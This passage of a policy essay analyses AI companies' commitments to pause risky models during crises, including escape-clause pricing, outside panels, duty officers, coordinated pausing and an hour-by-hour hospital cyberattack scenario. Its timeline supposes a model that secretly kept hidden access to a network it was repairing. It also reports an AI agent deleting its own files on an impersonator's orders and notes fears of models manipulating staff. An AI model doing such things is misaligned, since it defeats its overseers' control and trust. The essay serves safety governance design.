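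| Situation | What continuing seems to be worth | After paying 30 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine emergency | 50 | 20 | Continue |
| Ordinary pressure | 15 | −15 | Pause |
| Ordinary pressure, exaggerated by a crisis | 40 | 10 | Continue |

Any price between 15 and 50 separates the first two cases. A price of 20 would be ideal because it equals the harm the company ignores. At 30, the company would also pause in a few cases where it should continue, such as one worth 25.

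The penalty for breaking a pause commitment could be financial. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, suggests that companies post bonds, which they would forfeit if they failed to act when their own declared triggers were met. No AI company has posted one. Bad publicity is another possible penalty, but it is unreliable, since a company that breaks its commitment in order to help hospitals during a war may well be praised for it.

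The clause fails in the third case. Continuing is still worth 15, but in the crisis the company thinks it is worth 40, so it pays the 30 and carries on. Raising the price to 45 would solve this, as long as somebody knew in advance how much a crisis would distort the company's judgment. If the company instead thought continuing was worth 60, no single price would work, because a price above 60 would also stop a clear-headed company from continuing in a genuine emergency, where continuing is worth 50.

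The argument for an outside judge is that the pressure of an emergency wouldn't change its assessment. But a developer knows better than any judge how much its customers need the model, and it has a reason to exaggerate that need. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2005) studies a similar problem in trade agreements, where governments can use escape clauses but each has private information about the political pressure it is under.

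Whether a judge helps therefore depends on how often the judge is wrong. Suppose that eight out of ten crises involve only ordinary pressure and two are genuine emergencies. Without a judge, the company invokes the clause every time. In each of the eight ordinary crises it gains 15 and risks 20, for a total net loss of 40. A judge who gets all ten right avoids that loss. But wrongly refusing a genuine emergency gives up 50 to avoid a risk of 20, a net loss of 30. A judge who makes one such mistake is therefore still slightly better than no judge, but one who makes two is worse.

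### Getting somebody to raise the question

If people neglect the question of a pause during a crisis, nobody will bring it to a judge, so the remedy has to start without anyone asking for it.

The trading halts of March 2020 are the best evidence that an automatic trigger can hold during a panic. But those halts were triggered by a share index, a single number that everyone can see, and there is no such number for the danger from an AI model. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett consider the danger threshold one of the most important and most difficult parts of any pausing scheme. They also worry that developers could run their tests so that models stay just below it. Still, a somewhat arbitrary threshold may be better than a vague one. Mengesha cites experiments in which people had to contribute money to avert a catastrophe, and cooperation collapsed when they did not know where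 the danger threshold lay.

A trigger could also start a discussion instead of a pause. If the system failed a test, for example, a named person might have to ask the crisis team within an hour whether to pause it. This would take little effort, and it would keep the team from overlooking the question, even if they decided not to pause.

Another remedy is to let the people closest to the evidence halt training themselves. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) designs such a system for a hypothetical US government project. Any member of the technical staff could order an immediate halt to a training run. A designated duty officer would carry it out, and would avoid interacting with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member might have to justify the halt in writing within an hour, and longer halts would need approval from increasingly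 senior people, up to the board.

Other industries offer encouraging precedents for letting employees pause AI work, but not close ones. Toyota lets anyone on a production line pull a cord to stop it, and many industrial employers let workers refuse a dangerous job. But restarting a production line is routine, and refusing a job doesn't halt a whole project. Neither practice shows that a junior engineer would interrupt a training run that the company's future seemed to depend on.

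Giving people the authority to pause an AI system may achieve little on its own. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. A few tried to help, but nobody pressed the marked stop button, which anyone may use. He died ten days later. A pause commitment in a policy document is even easier to overlook than a button in front of people who can see the danger.

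The opposite risk is that people halt a project too readily or in bad faith. A spy or a disgruntled employee could do so by inventing a safety concern. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts some of this risk, since a halt that needs senior approval to last more than an hour can't do much damage. The duty officer also has to know who is calling. Perez reports a case in which an AI agent shut itself down and deleted its files on the orders of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

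Drills could make pausing an AI system a practised response. Hastings-Woodhouse takes as a model CRITIC, a US government system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department still runs exercises with a target of under ten minutes. CRITIC speeds up the delivery of warnings, but a president can still ignore them. In the experiment with officer cadets, training protected teamwork, but nobody seems to have tested whether rehearsing a pause makes people more likely to order one.

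### Giving the decision to someone outside the crisis

The perception route needs a different remedy, because people do discuss the warning but misjudge it. A separate decision-maker, not responsible for handling the emergency, could assess the danger. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts that would have to approve each major step by a supermajority, such as starting a training run or giving a model access to new systems. If the rule were two-thirds of a nine-member board, four members could block a step by voting against it. The step would also be blocked if the board were too distracted to vote.

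The regulators who paused a vaccine in 2021 are the nearest real example of such a board, which remains a proposal for AI companies. Its members could also be swayed by the mood of the people who brief them during a crisis, so it would help if the testers reported to them directly.

Even a good judge may find an exception hard to end. In 2004 the constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman proposed a rule for emergency powers after terrorist attacks. The executive could act alone for a week or two. After that, a majority of the legislature would have to approve the powers for two months, then 60% for another two months, then 70%, and then 80% for every later extension. To keep the powers, the executive would have to convince more and more of its opponents that the emergency was real.

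South Africa's constitution limits a state of emergency to 21 days unless parliament extends it, by a majority the first time and by 60% after that. But when COVID-19 arrived, the government declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, which let a minister extend it one month at a time. It lasted more than two years. A strict emergency clause is therefore not enough if a looser power is also available. An AI company might similarly amend its policy instead of using its emergency clause.

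### Emergency orders that did not expire

Emergency orders to American power plants are a recent test of ordinary expiry dates. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the US Department of Energy order a plant to run during a war or an energy emergency. An order that conflicts with environmental rules can last 90 days, but the department may renew it as long as it considers the order necessary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*.

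The J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close at the end of May 2025. Its owner had spent years arranging replacements, and the state regulator and the regional grid operator had approved the plan. Shortly before the closing date, the US Department of Energy ordered the plant to stay open. It has since renewed the order six times, most recently until 12 February 2027.

Campbell is typical. The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026), which runs to 13 November, lists eleven times when a 90-day order for one of eight power plants was about to expire. The department renewed the order each time without a day's gap. EconoTimes' *Energy Department keeps Pennsylvania power units available through winter* (2026) reports that it renewed another, for the Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania, a week after the list ends.

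Other orders on the same list did expire. Between May and October the department issued thirteen short orders at the request of utilities and grid operators. It extended three of them once, and none lasted longer than 16 days. A 90-day order requested by Guam's power authority ended in early November, and the list includes no renewal. The requesters wanted help with a particular shortage, whereas the administration has a general policy of supporting coal. The emergencies also differed, because a few days of tight supply have a clear end, while fear of future shortages can continue indefinitely. Either difference could explain why only some orders expired, and neither has much to do with the expiry date.

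The department also pays almost nothing to invoke its power. Campbell's owner says it has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open, and it wants to recover such costs from electricity customers, according to *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026). A cost for invoking the clause can't discourage the person who invokes it if somebody else pays.

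Review of the emergency orders took months. In January 2026, the Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) answered objections to an order for Eddystone that the department had issued more than seven months earlier. The D.C. Circuit did not rule on the first Campbell order until September 2026, almost 16 months after it began. *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) held that section 202(c) covers only a risk of substantial harm that requires immediate action by the department in particular. The judges threw the order out, as Howland (2026) reports in *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*.

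Nine weeks later the department issued its seventh Campbell order. It disagrees with the ruling and has asked the full court to rehear the case. The department says the plant is needed to prevent blackouts, while environmental groups say there is no evidence it has ever prevented one (Daly, 2026, *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*).

An exception to a pause commitment can become permanent, even with an expiry date, if the person who wants it can also renew it. Under a rule like Ackerman's, the department would have needed approval from four-fifths of Congress from the fourth renewal onward. A developer could also use the court's definition of an emergency in its own policy. It might then have to show that the need is immediate and that no other model or supplier can meet it.

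### Making it cheaper to stop

Better judgment doesn't help on the cost route, where stopping really would do too much harm, but preparation can reduce that harm.

Short pauses are the simplest way to do so, and they partly answer the objection that false alarms are expensive. In the running example, a full pause costs 10, so pausing fully after each of 100 warnings costs 1,000. Suppose the company instead stops for a day after each warning, at a cost of 1, and a day of checks clears 90 of them. The total is then 100 for the short pauses plus 100 for the ten full pauses, or 200. But each real danger the checks miss adds an expected loss of 1,000. If two of the 100 warnings are real, the short pauses are cheaper only if the checks have less than a 40% chance of missing each danger.

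Besides costing money, false alarms can do other harm. Mengesha points out that they damage a system's credibility and create pressure to relax its standards. Fewer long pauses should reduce these problems too.

If a short pause lapses automatically after a day, busy people may neglect to review the evidence before the model restarts. It would be safer for the pause to continue until a named reviewer signs a decision to resume. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting a higher standard for resuming than for avoiding a pause.

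The objection that the risky system may be the best defense in the emergency is harder to answer. Keeping a safer model ready would help. If stopping the new model causes a loss of 50 and an older one can do 70% of its work, the loss falls to 15, which is less than the expected harm of 20. With these numbers, the pause is worthwhile only if the older model can do more than 60% of the work.

Developers can already switch between models in ordinary use. Perez describes how Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. The government then forced Anthropic to withdraw the model, and access returned in stages after Anthropic trained a new filter against the weakness that worried officials. Switching and partial restoration are therefore feasible, but neither example involved hospitals under attack. Keeping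 a backup ready also takes computing power and regular practice, and the backup may share the flaw that caused the warning. If no backup is good enough, the company should probably use the emergency clause to keep the new model running for the people who need it.

A company that pauses can also lose staff. Engineers who train frontier models may have nothing to do, and those who own shares could watch their savings shrink. Some might join a competitor that is still building. Employees also have power over a company's directors. When OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days.

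A company could give each engineer a safety project to join during a pause, offer paid leave, and pay more of their salary in cash. Alaga and Schuett add that developers should plan other uses for idle computers and avoid promising release dates. These ideas are sensible but have little evidence to support them. They would matter more in a pause lasting months than in one lasting days.

### Stopping together

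A company may still refuse to pause because its rivals won't. Alaga and Schuett proposed a coordinated scheme in 2023. If a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the developer pauses work on it and on similar models. Other developers are told and pause similar work too. They all resume only after someone has analyzed the danger and put safeguards in place.

The scheme could rely on public pressure, a contract between companies, a single auditor who tests every company's models, or a law. Alaga and Schuett find the auditor particularly promising, because the tests would be consistent and the companies wouldn't have to police one another. In a survey they cite, 93% of 51 experts agreed that leading AI companies should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. They were agreeing only in principle, though, and no group of developers has carried out such a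 pause.

A pause commitment could fail in several ways. Competition law may forbid companies from agreeing to stop work. If the penalty in its contract is too low, a company might pay it and carry on. If different auditors tested different companies, a developer that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up. One dangerous company outside the scheme could also be enough to cause the harm the pause was meant to prevent.

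Mengesha's alternative requires less of competitors. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans with a public authority, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Each could then see, before an emergency, where the plans conflicted. A rival's promise to pause is some reassurance, but it doesn't prove that the rival will do so.

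Governments can draft agreements before anyone is willing to sign them. Chatham House cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits a group of gases used in refrigeration. A full American draft existed years before countries were ready to agree. The think tank recommends settling an agreement's scope and main duties in advance, while leaving other parts for negotiators to adapt to the crisis. This would shorten the wait for a common pause, but it wouldn't help a company that has to decide within a day.

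Rivals' behavior matters less over such a short period, because a developer that halts training for one day loses very little of its lead even if nobody else stops. The objection is much stronger against a months-long pause, and none of these proposals fully resolves it.

### Orders to keep a model running

A company's promise cannot bind a government that can compel the company to act. If the US president used the Defense Production Act to demand a paused model, the company's bond, board and duty officer would make little legal difference.

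The government could bind itself by law. Spinoza wrote that even kings instruct their judges to enforce the law against the king's own commands. Chatham House wants emergency powers over AI to have preset triggers, limits that courts can enforce, and strict transparency. A law could apply similar limits to orders that keep a risky model running. The official issuing such an order might have to identify the warning in writing, explain why no other model would do, and persuade an independent reviewer to renew the order. The Campbell case suggests that the review must happen within days, since a ruling that takes more than a year gives officials time to renew an order repeatedly.

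Without such a law, a company can still prepare in ways that limit an override of its pause, though they don't prevent one. It can ask for a written order, comply only as far as the order requires, and keep everything else paused. It can also help its government customers use a second supplier, so officials have less reason to compel the company.

### A cyberattack, hour by hour

Suppose an attack disables computers at 40 hospitals. These hospitals and 160 unharmed ones use a developer's newest model to find intruders, and an older model can do half of that work. Once the warning arrives, using the newest model carries an expected harm of 20 in each group. Withdrawing it without a backup would cause a harm of 50 at the hospitals under attack and 10 at the others, but using the older model as a backup would reduce these harms to 25 and 5.

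| Hour | What happens | What the commitment requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The attack begins and executives form a crisis team | The duty officer and head of testing stay off the team |
| 3 | A tester finds that the newest model secretly left itself a way back into a test network it was repairing | The duty officer halts training and internal use at once |
| 4 | The tester's one-page report reaches the crisis team and an outside panel of five | A named person asks whether to pause customers' use |
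| 5 | The company compares the costs | The 160 unharmed hospitals switch to the older model |
| 6 | The crisis team asks to keep the newest model at the other 40 | The company puts up its bond |
| 8 | The panel agrees by three votes to two | The exception lasts 24 hours, and a person must approve every change the model makes |
| 32 | The first exception ends | Four of the five members vote to renew it for another 24 hours |
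| 40 | Investigators find the same hidden access at two hospitals | The panel ends the exception, and all the hospitals use the older model |

At hour 5, the decision about the unharmed hospitals is easy, because switching to the older model does 5 units of harm and avoids an expected 20. At the hospitals under attack, switching would do 25 units of harm, so continuing is slightly better. A single rule for all 200 hospitals would be wrong for one group. If the discovery at hour 40 raises the estimated probability of disaster from 2% to 10%, the expected harm of continuing rises to 100, and even the hospitals under attack are better off with the older model.

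Legal deadlines would come too late to drive these decisions, because the panel would have made its first decision long before any of them. California's 24-hour deadline for reporting an imminent danger to life would fall at about hour 27 if it applied to the tester's discovery. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists longer deadlines elsewhere. New York's law allows 72 hours, and a European code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. A company can act much faster than these deadlines require if it must. Perez cites an Axios report that the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable in June.

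The plan is most fragile at hour 3. If the tester has been pulled onto the crisis team, or assumes that someone else has called the duty officer, none of the later steps happen. The switch at hour 5 depends on engineers having rehearsed it, since an older model that fails when 160 hospitals connect at once could cause another emergency. At hour 32, two cautious panel members could have taken the newest model away from hospitals that still needed it, because renewing an exception requires four votes. That requirement also makes a bad exception harder to renew.

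An official might also order the company at hour 41 to keep the newest model running at all 200 hospitals. The company would probably have to obey, but it could keep training stopped. Unless the order forbade it, the company could also tell the hospitals what the tester and the investigators had found, and each hospital could then decide whether to disconnect.
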